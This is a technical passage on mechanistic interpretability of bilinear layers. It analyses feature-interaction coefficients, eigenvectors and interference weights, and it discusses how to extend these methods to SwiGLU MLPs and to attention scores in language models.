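The same paper reports an intervention on image classifiers but no corresponding experiment on the negation circuit. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors for the digit 3 to construct patterns that should activate one eigenvector at a time, then added the patterns to images of digits. The patterns reduced accuracy much more than versions with shuffled pixels did, and the model mistook more images for a 3. They constructed the patterns from the weights alone, so the eigenvectors let them correctly predict this failure without running the model.

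Removing the sentiment and negation features and measuring the score of the not-good feature would not fill this gap. Apart from any change in normalization, the result follows from the coefficients by algebra. A useful test has to measure something that the coefficients don't determine, such as the model's preference between "safe" and "dangerous" as the next word. One could use four versions of a short story:

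| Story so far | Ends in "it was" | Ends in "it was not" |
|---|---|---|
| The ladder was old and broken. | "dangerous" fits | "safe" fits |
| The ladder was new and strong. | "safe" fits | "dangerous" fits |

Let L be the log-probability of "safe" minus that of "dangerous". The size of the reversal is then

R = [L(broken, not) − L(broken)] − [L(strong, not) − L(strong)]

If "not" changed the probability of "safe" by the same amount in both stories, the two brackets would be equal and R would be zero. R therefore measures the interaction between sentiment and negation in the model's predictions. Researchers would need many such stories, including some with words that rarely follow "not" in TinyStories, to distinguish a general reversal from memorized phrases.

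The next step would be to remove the circuit's contribution at the end of each story. For each input, one would calculate the two-eigenvector score, then subtract enough of the not-good feature's decoder direction from the MLP's output to lower the feature's score by that amount. If the two-eigenvector score were negative, one would add the direction instead. This would remove most of the circuit's effect on both output features, because their decoder directions are nearly opposite.

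If the circuit is responsible for the reversal, R should fall sharply, while the predictions after "it was" should barely change. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much of the fall came from disturbing the model in general. A small fall in R would suggest that other parts of the model cause most of the reversal, but later layers might instead be compensating for the missing contribution.

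A second test could replace the negative-sentiment features with positive ones in the MLP's input at the word "not" in the broken-ladder story, leaving the residual stream, the normalization divisor and the reconstruction error unchanged. The not-good feature should switch off, the not-bad feature should switch on, and the prediction should move from "safe" towards "dangerous". Only the change in prediction would be new evidence about the circuit's importance, but the changes in the two features would check that the named sentiment features carry enough of the sentiment.

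### Tokens as a dictionary

Pearce and colleagues got the quotation-mark result in their workshop paper without SAEs. Their one-layer model had eight attention heads, 1,024-dimensional vectors and about 22 million parameters. Because the model had no normalization or biases, the MLP's input was exactly the sum of the current token's embedding and whatever the attention heads had copied from the text so far. The tokens themselves could therefore serve as the dictionary, with no reconstruction error and no labels to guess.

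Suppose that t_A is the embedding of an earlier token, t_B is the embedding of the current token, and O is the matrix that a given head applies to what it copies. If Q is the interaction matrix for a possible next token, the interaction is

g = (O t_A)ᵀ Q t_B

Its contribution to the next token's score is 2g times the attention that the head pays to the earlier token.

In these stories, quotation marks appear only at the beginning or end of speech. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a head has about 16.8 million possible pairs of earlier and current tokens. In the head described earlier, 99 of the 100 largest weights pair a verb of speaking with a comma or colon, which is where speech begins. Another head's largest weights pair an earlier quotation mark with punctuation, which is where a closing quotation mark belongs.

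| Opening head: earlier and current token | Weight | Closing head: earlier and current token | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "saying", comma | 3.79 | quotation mark, comma | 18.67 |
| "shouts", comma | 3.76 | quotation mark, exclamation mark | 15.27 |
| "say", comma | 3.69 | quotation mark, colon | 14.89 |
| "says", comma | 3.64 | quotation mark, question mark | 13.18 |

The result for the opening head is convincing because the rule for opening a quotation is known in advance, and the weights alone were enough to recover it from millions of pairs. The closing head is less clear, because its 20 largest weights also combine an earlier quotation mark with "say", "exclaimed", "because" and "if". Pearce and colleagues suggest that this head also makes a new quotation more likely once the text has contained one. This would explain "say" and "exclaimed", but not obviously "because" and "if".

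As with the negation circuit, the paper reports no ablation. A test would need to check whether the head attends to the verb in real stories and whether removing the interaction makes the quotation mark less likely. This would be simpler than testing the negation circuit, because no later layers could compensate for the removal.

In a token dictionary, the current token's self-interaction is the MLP's contribution to predicting the next token from the current one alone. In a version of the model with 512-dimensional vectors, Pearce and colleagues found that many of the largest contributions completed ambiguous fragments, such as "capt" in "captured" or "st" in "stalk". Predictions of fixed pairs such as "each other" came mainly from the direct path that bypasses the MLP.

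They also found some large self-interactions that made no sense and suggested noise or the limited rank of the matrices as possible causes. Overlap between the embeddings is probably partly responsible, since this model had eight times as many tokens as dimensions.

Token dictionaries are of little use for the layer that contains the negation circuit. By layer 4, the input also includes the outputs of three earlier MLPs, so it is no longer just a sum of embeddings that attention has copied. No single token represents a property such as "something bad is happening in this story", so finding a direction for it requires an SAE or a similar method.

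## How sparse and how low-rank the interaction matrices are

The negation circuit is easy to interpret because a few interactions and two eigenvectors describe much of what it computes. Other output features could be simple in three ways: few of their coefficients could be large, few of their pairs could be active on any one token, or a few eigenvectors could reproduce their scores. None of these properties implies the others. The interaction matrices below all use a dictionary of 512 perpendicular features, which form 131,328 pairs.

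| Interaction matrix | Non-zero coefficients | Non-zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Two features interact with each other | 1 | 2 |
| 256 separate pairs interact, with no feature in common | 256 | 512 |
| One eigenvector overlaps equally with every feature | 131,328 | 1 |
| Random numbers | 131,328 | 512 |

If an SAE keeps 30 of the 512 features, 465 pairs are active on each token in all four cases.

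### Active pairs

In the six-layer model, at most 465 of the 2,098,176 pairs of input features, or 0.02%, can contribute to an output feature's score on a given token. For the 30 active output features together, that is at most 13,950 interactions, out of about 4.3 billion across all output features. Pearce and colleagues note that researchers could study the statistics of these active interactions, but they don't report any.

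This sparsity comes from the SAE, not from the layer's weights. Replacing W, V and P with random numbers would leave the count at 465. A larger dictionary would make the interactions look even sparser without changing the layer. With 8,192 features there are about 33.6 million pairs, so the active share would fall from one in 4,500 to one in 72,000.

Explaining one token means reading up to 465 active pairs, but explaining the whole layer takes far more. A million tokens contain up to 465 million active pairs, an average of about 220 for each distinct pair, though the real distribution is probably very uneven. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, cite a similar case from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together.

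### The sizes of the coefficients

In Pearce and colleagues' histogram of self-interactions and cross-interactions, the cross-interactions have a standard deviation of 0.004. It's unclear from the caption whether the histogram covers only the not-good feature. They don't report sparsity across all output features, so we don't know how many have a few coefficients that stand out as clearly as those in the negation circuit.

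A standard deviation doesn't show whether the interactions are sparse. If about 2.1 million cross-interactions have a standard deviation of 0.004, they could all be about 0.004 in size, or 373 of them could be 0.3 and the rest zero. The standard deviation is more useful for judging individual coefficients. The largest of 2.1 million normally distributed values with this standard deviation would be about 0.02, so a coefficient well above that is unlikely to have come from such a distribution.

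At least 56% of the table's entries must be non-zero unless the whole matrix is zero, because the 131,328 free numbers in a symmetric 512 × 512 matrix determine all 2.1 million coefficients. Features i and j have a coefficient of zero only if dⱼ is perpendicular to Qdᵢ. If any 512 features are linearly independent, as they almost certainly are in a trained SAE, at most 511 features can be perpendicular to a non-zero vector. For the same reason, Qdᵢ can be zero for at most 511 features. At least 1,537 features therefore have at least 1,537 non-zero coefficients each, and 1,537² is 56% of 2,048². A trained matrix probably has no exact zeros, since ordinary training doesn't push individual coefficients to zero.

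Sparsity can therefore mean only that most coefficients are small. Even then, overlap between features obscures it. Suppose that the feature directions are random and that the layer computes a single product, between features 1 and 2, with a coefficient of 0.5. The cross-interactions are then approximately:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Typical size | Share of total squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
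| Features 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Feature 1 or 2 with another feature | 4,092 | 0.022 | 32% |
| Two other features | 2,092,035 | 0.0014 | 64% |

The one intended coefficient is more than twenty times as large as the typical coefficient in either of the other groups, but it makes up only 4% of the sum of the squared coefficients.

A common way to summarize such a table in one number is

(L₁/L₂)² = (Σ |g|)² / Σ g²

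If m coefficients are equal in size and the rest are zero, the result is m. Small values add little, so the list 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 gives 1.64. Multiplying all the coefficients by the same number doesn't change the result, which is useful because encoder directions can differ in length. Pearce and colleagues used this measure on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of digit classifiers, as a continuous version of counting non-zero entries.

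The measure can greatly overstate how many feature interactions matter. For the layer above, which computes a single product, it gives about 720,000, compared with about 1.3 million for a table of normally distributed random numbers. A researcher could still use it to compare a trained layer with a random one, as Farnik and colleagues did with slopes, or apply it to the contributions that pairs of features make on real text.

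A rescaled version of L₁/L₂ makes it easier to compare dictionaries of different sizes. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses (L₁/L₂ − 1)/(√n − 1), where n is the number of values, to encourage features to be active on few inputs. This measure is 0 when only one value is non-zero and 1 when all values are equal in size. It is 0.58 for the single product and 0.80 for the random table.

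### Interference weights

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied how to separate useful weights from those that arise only because features overlap. They trained a small network to copy 100 sparse features through a 20-dimensional space. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but the overlap also connected different features. When they trained a second network from a different random start, each feature's connection to itself was again clearly positive, but the connections between different features were unrelated to those in the first network.

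The useful connections in this network were also larger, so a size threshold could pick them out. Olah and colleagues then built a harder case, in which a network had to compute a sparse set of connections between 128 features through 16 dimensions. Useful and interfering connections had similar sizes, so no threshold separated them. Olah and colleagues had seen the same overlap earlier in a feature of a real language model.

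They considered two definitions of interference, one based on how a weight differs from the value it would have in a network large enough to avoid superposition, and one based on whether removing the weight raises the loss. Both take too much compute to apply easily to every weight, so they also tried simpler measures: the weight's size, how often it has an effect, the average size of that effect, and a version of that average that counts strongly active targets more. They described all their results as preliminary.

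One of their experiments suggests that the largest coefficients may even be among the least used. They trained a network on two groups of features that never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more in size than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. A large weight between two features that never occur together doesn't raise the training loss, so nothing keeps it small.

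Turner and colleagues found interference weights in a real but tiny language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They approximated its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out the connections between tokens, features and predictions, which produced about 331 million weights. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token. "Utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection could only make the predictions worse. Other large weights were helpful, such as those connecting a feature for Chinese text to fragments of Chinese characters, which were that feature's largest.

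Ranking the weights by their effect on the model's predictions worked much better than ranking them by size. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. But nearly half of a random sample of weights were at least slightly helpful on average, so even a perfect filter would leave tens of millions to interpret. Turner and colleagues estimate, though, that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit.

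These experiments concern connections from one feature to another. A bilinear coefficient involves two input features, so there are many more coefficients to check, and overlap on either input can cause interference. The cheap measures carry over easily, though. The average contribution of a pair of different features to an output feature's score is

2 |gᵢⱼ| E[zᵢzⱼ]

where E[zᵢzⱼ] is the average product of the two activations over a sample of text. It is zero for features that never occur together, however large their coefficient.

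Costa and Tolooshams point out that, for interference inside an SAE, an average can give the same result for frequent weak co-activation as for rare strong co-activation. Averages of this kind have the same problem with coefficients. A pair with a coefficient of 0.02 that is active on 10% of tokens has the same average contribution as one with a coefficient of 0.4 that is active on 0.5% of tokens. With activations of 1, the weaker pair adds 0.04 to the score each time and the stronger pair adds 0.8, so the stronger pair is much more likely to determine whether the output feature is active. Averaging only over tokens where the output feature is active would help identify such pairs.

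Weighting by co-occurrence also makes the result depend on a sample of text, which gives up part of the advantage of working from weights. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attacker can construct misleading inputs that activate combinations of features never found in natural data. A coefficient that looks irrelevant on ordinary text could then affect the output. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less than useful ones for judging whether a model is aligned, but they say this needs serious scrutiny.

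Overlap can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), networks arranged correlated features so that their overlap reinforced the signal. If "bad" and "sad" usually occur together and have similar directions, an interaction between "not" and "bad" will also produce one between "not" and "sad", which may be what the model needs. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also distinguishes features that share directions because they rarely occur together from features that share them because their meanings are related. A filter that removed every coefficient due to overlap would remove those from both kinds of sharing.

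Judging weights one at a time can also mislead, because removing several together can have a different effect from removing each alone. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) addresses this by learning a ranking of the weights and measuring the loss when only the top ones remain. On a toy model with 128 × 128 connections, the method found a subset that gave a lower loss than the full set. A similar test on a bilinear layer would remove interactions from the scores in order of importance and measure how well the model still predicted text.

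### How few eigenvectors predict an output feature

An interaction matrix with no obvious sparsity may still have a few dominant eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of the not-good feature's matrix with those of a random symmetric matrix with normally distributed entries of the same standard deviation. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out. Nearly all eigenvalues of an n × n random symmetric matrix lie within 2s√n of zero, where s is the standard deviation of the entries. With s = 0.004 and n = 512, this limit is 0.18, so both outliers are more than three times the size expected by chance.

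The other 510 eigenvalues still make up most of the matrix. The squares of the two outliers add up to 0.82, while the squares of all the entries add up to about 512² × 0.004² = 4.2, so the two eigenvectors account for only about a fifth of the matrix's squared size. Both calculations are rough estimates because they assume that 0.004, the standard deviation of the interactions between features, also applies to the entries of this matrix.

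Two eigenvectors can nevertheless predict the output well without reproducing the matrix, because the small terms have both signs and partly cancel, and inputs that strongly activate the feature presumably align with the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Pearce and colleagues tested such predictions on three bilinear models, using one layer about two thirds of the way through each. One is the six-layer TinyStories model. The other two were trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. One has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 335 million parameters.

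For each output feature, they kept the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and calculated the score from these alone. They then measured how well this score correlated with the feature's actual activation, using only tokens on which the feature was active. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily as they added more. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Low correlations occurred mainly among features with weak activations.

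A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to 42% of the variance, and 0.75 to 56%. That is a lot for one or two eigenvectors out of at least 512, but it leaves roughly half the variance unexplained. The not-good feature in the negation circuit has a correlation of 0.76 on active tokens, so two eigenvectors describe it about as well as they describe many other features. Pearce and colleagues may have picked a circuit that is easier to read than most, but its rank doesn't seem unusually low.

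Like the one for the not-good feature, this calculation uses the layer's whole input, so these correlations don't measure how well a few interactions between named input features would predict the output.

The results may also understate how simple the computation is on real text. An eigenvector with a moderate eigenvalue can contribute more than one with a larger eigenvalue if inputs have larger components along it. Choosing eigenvectors by their average contribution could therefore give higher correlations with the same number of eigenvectors, but it would require data.

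Training also affects the number of important eigenvectors. In digit classifiers, Pearce and colleagues found that weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, eliminated many small eigenvalues but hardly changed the leading eigenvectors. The effect of adding noise to the images is less clear. In the main text, they associate more noise with a lower rank, but in the appendix, where they measured the eigenvalues with (L₁/L₂)², they found that noise increased the number of important eigenvectors. The paper doesn't repeat these experiments on language models, which had a weight decay of 0.1 instead of the 1.0 used for digits.

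### The effect of training the SAE for longer

The correlations depend heavily on how long the output SAE has trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of one MLP in the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. They calculated the correlations with two eigenvectors over 100,000 activations, leaving out features that were active fewer than ten times.

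| Relative training time | Normalized squared error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

"Loss recovered" measures how much of the model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the MLP's output. The five SAEs are nearly equal on both of the usual measures. A researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction error levelled off could conclude that the layer's computations were far more complicated than they would appear with longer training.

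The layer's weights were the same in all five cases, so the difference must come from the SAEs. Each output feature's interaction matrix depends on its encoder direction, and a poorly chosen direction would mix several unrelated computations, so its matrix would need many eigenvectors. Longer training seems to turn the encoder directions towards outputs that the layer computes more simply. This is some evidence that the features reflect the layer's computation, because SAE training uses only activations and doesn't reward low rank.

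The change varied across features. In the SAEs with little training, the correlations formed two groups, one high and one low. With more training, the distribution shifted towards high values and the two groups disappeared. This could mean that features settle at different times. Pearce and colleagues describe the change as a hidden transition near convergence, but the mean still rose by 0.07 in the last doubling of training time, so the process may not have finished.

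Even the longest-trained SAE had a mean correlation of 0.59 using two eigenvectors, lower than the 0.65 that Pearce and colleagues found using one eigenvector in the main test. The dictionaries in the training-time experiment had 16 features per dimension, compared with four in the main test. A larger dictionary might need more training because each feature is active less often. But Pearce and colleagues found that a feature's frequency was mostly unrelated to how well the eigenvectors predicted it, which counts against this explanation. Repeating the experiment with several dictionary sizes, and training each until the correlation stopped rising, would help test it.

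### What the correlations leave out

Counting only active tokens removes most of the data. In the six-layer model, TopK keeps 30 of 2,048 features, so the average feature is active on 1.5% of tokens. The test does not penalize high predictions on the other 98.5%. Pearce and colleagues justify excluding inactive tokens by noting that these have mostly small, noisy scores and generally lower correlations. This is a reasonable way to study strong activations, but an explanation of a feature should also account for when it is inactive.

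The two-dimensional negation example shows what can go wrong. The output is x₁x₂, where x₁ is the activation of "not" and x₂ is the activation of "bad". The positive eigenvector contributes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² to this output. Suppose "not" has activation 1 or 2 and "bad" has activation 1, 2 or 3.

| "not" | "bad" | Actual score | Positive eigenvector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
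| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6.25 |

Over these six cases, the correlation is 0.98. But as shown earlier, the positive eigenvector also responds to "bad" without "not", and a correlation computed only on active tokens can't reveal this error. An explanation based on one eigenvector can therefore be wrong even when the correlation is high.

A better test would measure how often the approximation predicts a high score where the feature is inactive, and how much the model's predictions worsen when the approximation replaces the actual scores. Either measurement would also detect errors of scale.

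A comparison with random output directions would also help, because the published correlations have no such baseline. The mean correlation of 0.17 for the least-trained SAE is some evidence that high values are not automatic, but that SAE already contained a group of well-predicted features.

### Why a few terms can still be hard to interpret

Even if better tests confirmed that a few coefficients or eigenvectors were enough, researchers would still have to work out what each one meant.

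Experiments on models with very few non-zero weights suggest that sparsity makes individual weights easier to describe, but most of the non-zero weights still had no reliable short description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of when individual weights mattered. They then removed each weight everywhere except where its description applied, and checked whether keeping it there preserved at least 75% of its effect. On text not used to write the descriptions, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights reliably passed in two models with about 98% to 99% of their weights set to zero, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The experiment tested individual weights rather than interactions between features, and those interactions should be easier to describe if the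 features have clear meanings.

Eigenvectors can be hard to interpret because they may combine unrelated properties. Suppose two perpendicular features, with activations z₁ and z₂, both raise the same output. An eigenvector halfway between their directions, with an eigenvalue of 1, contributes

½(z₁ + z₂)² = ½z₁² + ½z₂² + z₁z₂

If the features never occur together, the last term is always zero, and the eigenvector acts as two separate detectors. Separating them gives the network no advantage, so the low rank comes from combining different features in one eigenvector. Pearce and colleagues expected this problem in language models, where each input contains only a few of the many possible words and properties. They illustrated it with digits that each occupy only one quarter of an image, where a single eigenvector could contain an unrelated pattern in each quarter.

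The eigenvectors for the word "swim" in their one-layer model support this expectation, though they are more readable than it might suggest. The first attempt mostly found grammatical patterns that apply to any verb, so they subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs. After that, one positive eigenvector was active when the subject was an aquatic animal, and a negative one was active for water people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The strongest positive eigenvector was the mixed one described earlier, which combined "love to" with putting on clothes (as in "swimsuit"). Both uses depended on a wider context of being near a pool or other water, so the eigenvector had a common theme but not a single meaning.

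Even an eigenvector with a clear pattern may not show what the layer does overall. In a digit classifier, the three images that most strongly activated the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s, so on its own it could be mistaken for a detector of 4s. Pearce and colleagues suggest that a negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, cancels its effect on such images.

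If two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their eigenvectors are equally valid eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the eigenvectors a long way within the plane while hardly affecting the output. Labels for the individual directions would then be unstable, and it would be better to interpret the plane as a whole. The not-good feature does not have this problem, because its two large eigenvalues have opposite signs and are far apart.

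Dooms and colleagues provide some support for interpreting several directions together. They trained autoencoders on language-model activations. Each feature in these autoencoders is a quadratic function of the input and has its own eigenvectors. For one feature, which was active on words related to the United States, they plotted the inputs along three of its eigenvectors. The points spread across all three dimensions and formed visible clusters of related meanings. Autoencoders built on different assumptions also recovered the same input subspaces, even though their individual dictionary entries differed.

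Applying dictionary learning to the weights themselves could also avoid the restriction to perpendicular eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues suggest decomposing the interaction tensor into sparse components whose directions can overlap. They expect this to matter most for matrices with many important eigenvalues, where perpendicular eigenvectors are least likely to each have a single meaning.

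## Applying the method beyond bilinear MLPs

The projection formula needs a layer whose output is a sum over pairs of inputs, and the MLPs in most large language models don't have this form. They use SwiGLU, which passes one side of the multiplication through a curved function. For a single neuron, let s = w·x and t = v·x. A bilinear neuron computes st, while a SwiGLU neuron computes s × Swish(t), where

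Swish(t) = t × sigmoid(βt)

and β is usually 1. As long as βt lies between −π and π, the neuron's value is

½ st + ¼β st² − (1/48)β³ st⁴ + …

Only the first term is pairwise. Since s and t are both weighted sums of features, st² contains products of three features and st⁴ contains products of five. A table of pairwise interactions therefore leaves part of the neuron's output unexplained, no matter how good the dictionary is.

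### Removing the gate by fine-tuning

All the unwanted terms contain β, so they vanish when β is 0, leaving ½st, a bilinear neuron with a factor of ½ that the output matrix P can absorb. Pearce and colleagues used this to convert TinyLlama-1.1B, which had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million tokens with β at 0.

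The further training used text from FineWeb, which differs from TinyLlama's original training data, so the change of data alone could have affected the loss. As a control, a second copy of the model received the same training with β unchanged. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, which corresponds to about 5% higher perplexity. Shazeer found a smaller gap for models trained from scratch, where the bilinear version's loss was 0.012 higher than SwiGLU's, though the two experiments used different models and data.

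The gap was still shrinking when the run ended after 400 million tokens, only 1/7,500 of TinyLlama's original training. Pearce and colleagues expected longer training and a better schedule to reduce it further. They tried only one schedule, on a single graphics processor, so how small the gap would become is unknown.

They report only the loss of the converted model. They did not train SAEs on it or calculate any feature interactions. All their results on SAE features come from models that had bilinear layers from the start, and the largest of these models has 335 million parameters. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, count only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse multilinear structure to interpret language models.

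Interactions calculated from a converted model would be exact for that model but might not describe the original, because fine-tuning can move a computation to other neurons or layers while preserving the loss. To check for this, one could train the output SAE on the original model and test whether its features are active on the same tokens after conversion. Conversion leaves normalization in place, so the coefficients would still need the correction for the input's length.

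Training a bilinear model from scratch avoids the question of whether conversion changed the model. In one set of models with about 500 million parameters, bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed almost equally well, and a model that also replaced softmax attention with a bilinear version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Their author estimated that the true difference could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better, because the bilinear attention had more parameters, the comparison assumed equal time per training step, and smaller versions had done much worse.

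### Fitting a quadratic to an ordinary layer

A researcher can also leave the model unchanged, approximate its MLP with a quadratic function, and analyse that function's coefficients. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) gives formulas for the quadratic approximation with the smallest average squared error when the inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a given mean and covariance.

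The simplest case is a ReLU neuron whose input u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best quadratic is approximately

0.2 + 0.5u + 0.2u²

It explains 97% of the variance in the neuron's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line. The fit is close for ordinary inputs and poor for extreme ones:

| u | ReLU(u) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 1.39 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
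| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.39 |

In a full layer, each neuron h has its own coefficient αₕ for the squared term. For normally distributed inputs, αₕ equals half the average second derivative of σ at that neuron. (For ReLU, whose slope changes only at zero, this is half the probability density of the neuron's input at zero.) The approximate interaction between two SAE features is then

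g_cij ≈ Σₕ αₕ (e_c·pₕ)(wₕ·dᵢ)(wₕ·dⱼ)

This is the projection formula with the same vector on both sides of the multiplication and an extra factor of αₕ. The approximation also has linear terms, which the constant input can represent just as it represents biases.

Belrose and Rigg's approach also covers gated units such as SwiGLU. If the inputs have a mean of zero and the layer has no biases, the best quadratic for a SwiGLU neuron is ½st plus linear terms. The pairwise term, ½st, is exactly what remains when β is set to 0, as in the previous method. If s and t are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the full quadratic explains about 82% of the neuron's variance, and ½st alone explains about 70%. This helps explain why Pearce and colleagues lowered β gradually and let the other weights adjust. It also suggests that a SwiGLU neuron is harder to approximate than a ReLU neuron.

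The approximation loses several guarantees of the bilinear formula. It has no terms for interactions among three or more features, so it misses effects like the three-feature correction in the earlier ReLU example. Least squares assigns part of any missing effect to the coefficients for pairs and single features, so a non-zero coefficient may not correspond to a separate pairwise effect in the layer. And because αₕ is an average over inputs, the coefficients change with the assumed mean and covariance even if the weights stay the same.

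The assumption of normally distributed inputs suits sparse SAE features badly, because a normal distribution with the same covariance would make every feature slightly active almost all the time. The approximation could therefore be accurate on average but wrong on the rare tokens where two particular features are strongly active together. Belrose and Rigg argue that the assumption stops the approximation from overfitting to a particular dataset. Where the assumption is too restrictive, they recommend starting from their formula and adjusting the coefficients on real data.

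Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classified handwritten digits. Quadratic functions explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on imitation images, which were drawn from a mixture of normal distributions, one for each digit. Digits are a favourable case because people have difficulty telling such imitations from real images.

Even in this small network, the exact formula for the mixture took too much computation. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 distinct squares and pairwise products, and the covariance matrix for these terms has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore solved the simpler case of a single standard normal distribution and then trained the coefficients on samples from the mixture.

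They also tracked the linear and quadratic approximations during training. Between about 500 and 4,000 steps, the share of variance left unexplained rose sharply for the linear approximation but hardly changed for the quadratic one. They compare the two most closely up to step 1,000. They interpret this as a stage in which the network learns mostly pairwise structure.

The approximations also predicted how the original network would fail. Belrose and Rigg calculated the ten input directions that matter to the linear approximation and removed them from the images one by one. The ReLU network's accuracy was below 50% after they removed four and close to chance after they removed all ten, although people could still read the digits. This is good evidence that the linear terms describe something the network uses, but it provides less evidence about the pairwise terms, which are the ones that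 matter for feature interactions.

Belrose and Rigg left transformers to future work. Interactions calculated this way in a language model would be estimates of unknown accuracy until somebody measures how much variance a quadratic explains in the model's MLPs, both overall and on the tokens where particular features are active.

### Feature interactions in attention scores

Attention scores need no conversion because they are already bilinear. Each attention head uses one linear map to compute a query vector for the current token and another to compute a key vector for each token it can attend to. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each token in proportion to its share.

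If x is the residual stream at the current token and x′ is the residual stream at the other token, the score is xᵀW_QK x′, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained SAEs on the residual stream and substituted their features for both vectors:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + terms for the SAE's constant vector and reconstruction error

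Here zᵢ is feature i's activation at the current token and z′ⱼ is feature j's activation at the other token. As in a bilinear MLP, the quantity in brackets depends only on the weights and the dictionary, and all the terms add up to the exact score.

The two sides of an attention score come from different tokens, so W_QK can't be made symmetric without changing the result. For example, "banana" at the other token and "yellow" at the current one may have a different coefficient from "yellow" at the other token and "banana" at the current one. Each ordered pair therefore appears once in the sum, without the factor of two in the bilinear MLP formula.

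The method is exact only up to the softmax, because a token's share of attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, they receive 88% and 12% of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 3 reduces the first token's share to 47%, although none of its feature interactions have changed. An interaction between a query-side feature and the SAE's constant vector on the key side adds the same amount to every token's score, which leaves the shares unchanged. An interaction between the constant vector on the query side and a key-side feature does affect the shares, and Kamath and colleagues found some that made a head attend to names in general.

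Two other complications depend on the architecture. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the linear maps with token position, so the coefficients depend on the distance between tokens. If the model normalizes the residual stream first, Kamath and colleagues replace the normalization with a linear approximation at the current input.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They expected it to work out the colour of a banana and then compare that with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two groups of attention heads compared the words directly. Interactions between "banana" and "yellow" features raised the scores of what they call concordance heads and lowered the scores of discordance heads. Replacing "yellow" with "red" had the opposite effect.

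The concordance heads and the discordance heads then passed on information that led to different answers. The same heads seemed to check simple sums. With "18+5=23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 was active on "23" and interacted with a feature for the number 5. This interaction raised the concordance heads' scores, whereas "18+6=23" raised the discordance heads' scores.

To test the banana explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature at the token "yellow", changing only the query-side input to the relevant heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing an answer from "No" to "Yes" needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because the model answers "Yes" only when several concordance heads detect a match. The negation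 circuit lacks a causal test of this kind.

Another example shows why a list of single features would not be enough. The model completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The relevant heads matched a "Mary" feature with a feature for the token after "Mary", and separately matched a feature for the names of aunts and uncles with itself. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the names of aunts and uncles, were weak. The interaction matrix therefore has rank at least 2, and the scores depend on which features are paired as well as on how many are active.

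Kamath and colleagues obtained these results from individual prompts, ranking each interaction by its coefficient times the two activations. They did not examine the whole table of coefficients, and a head may have other functions on other text. They also need gradients to trace features through the same model's MLPs, and they warn that these connections may hold only for the prompt studied.

The forum post *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* starts from the weights instead. It uses decoder directions from a 16,000-feature SAE, which Google DeepMind published for one of its Gemma 2 models, to examine the attention heads in the following layer.

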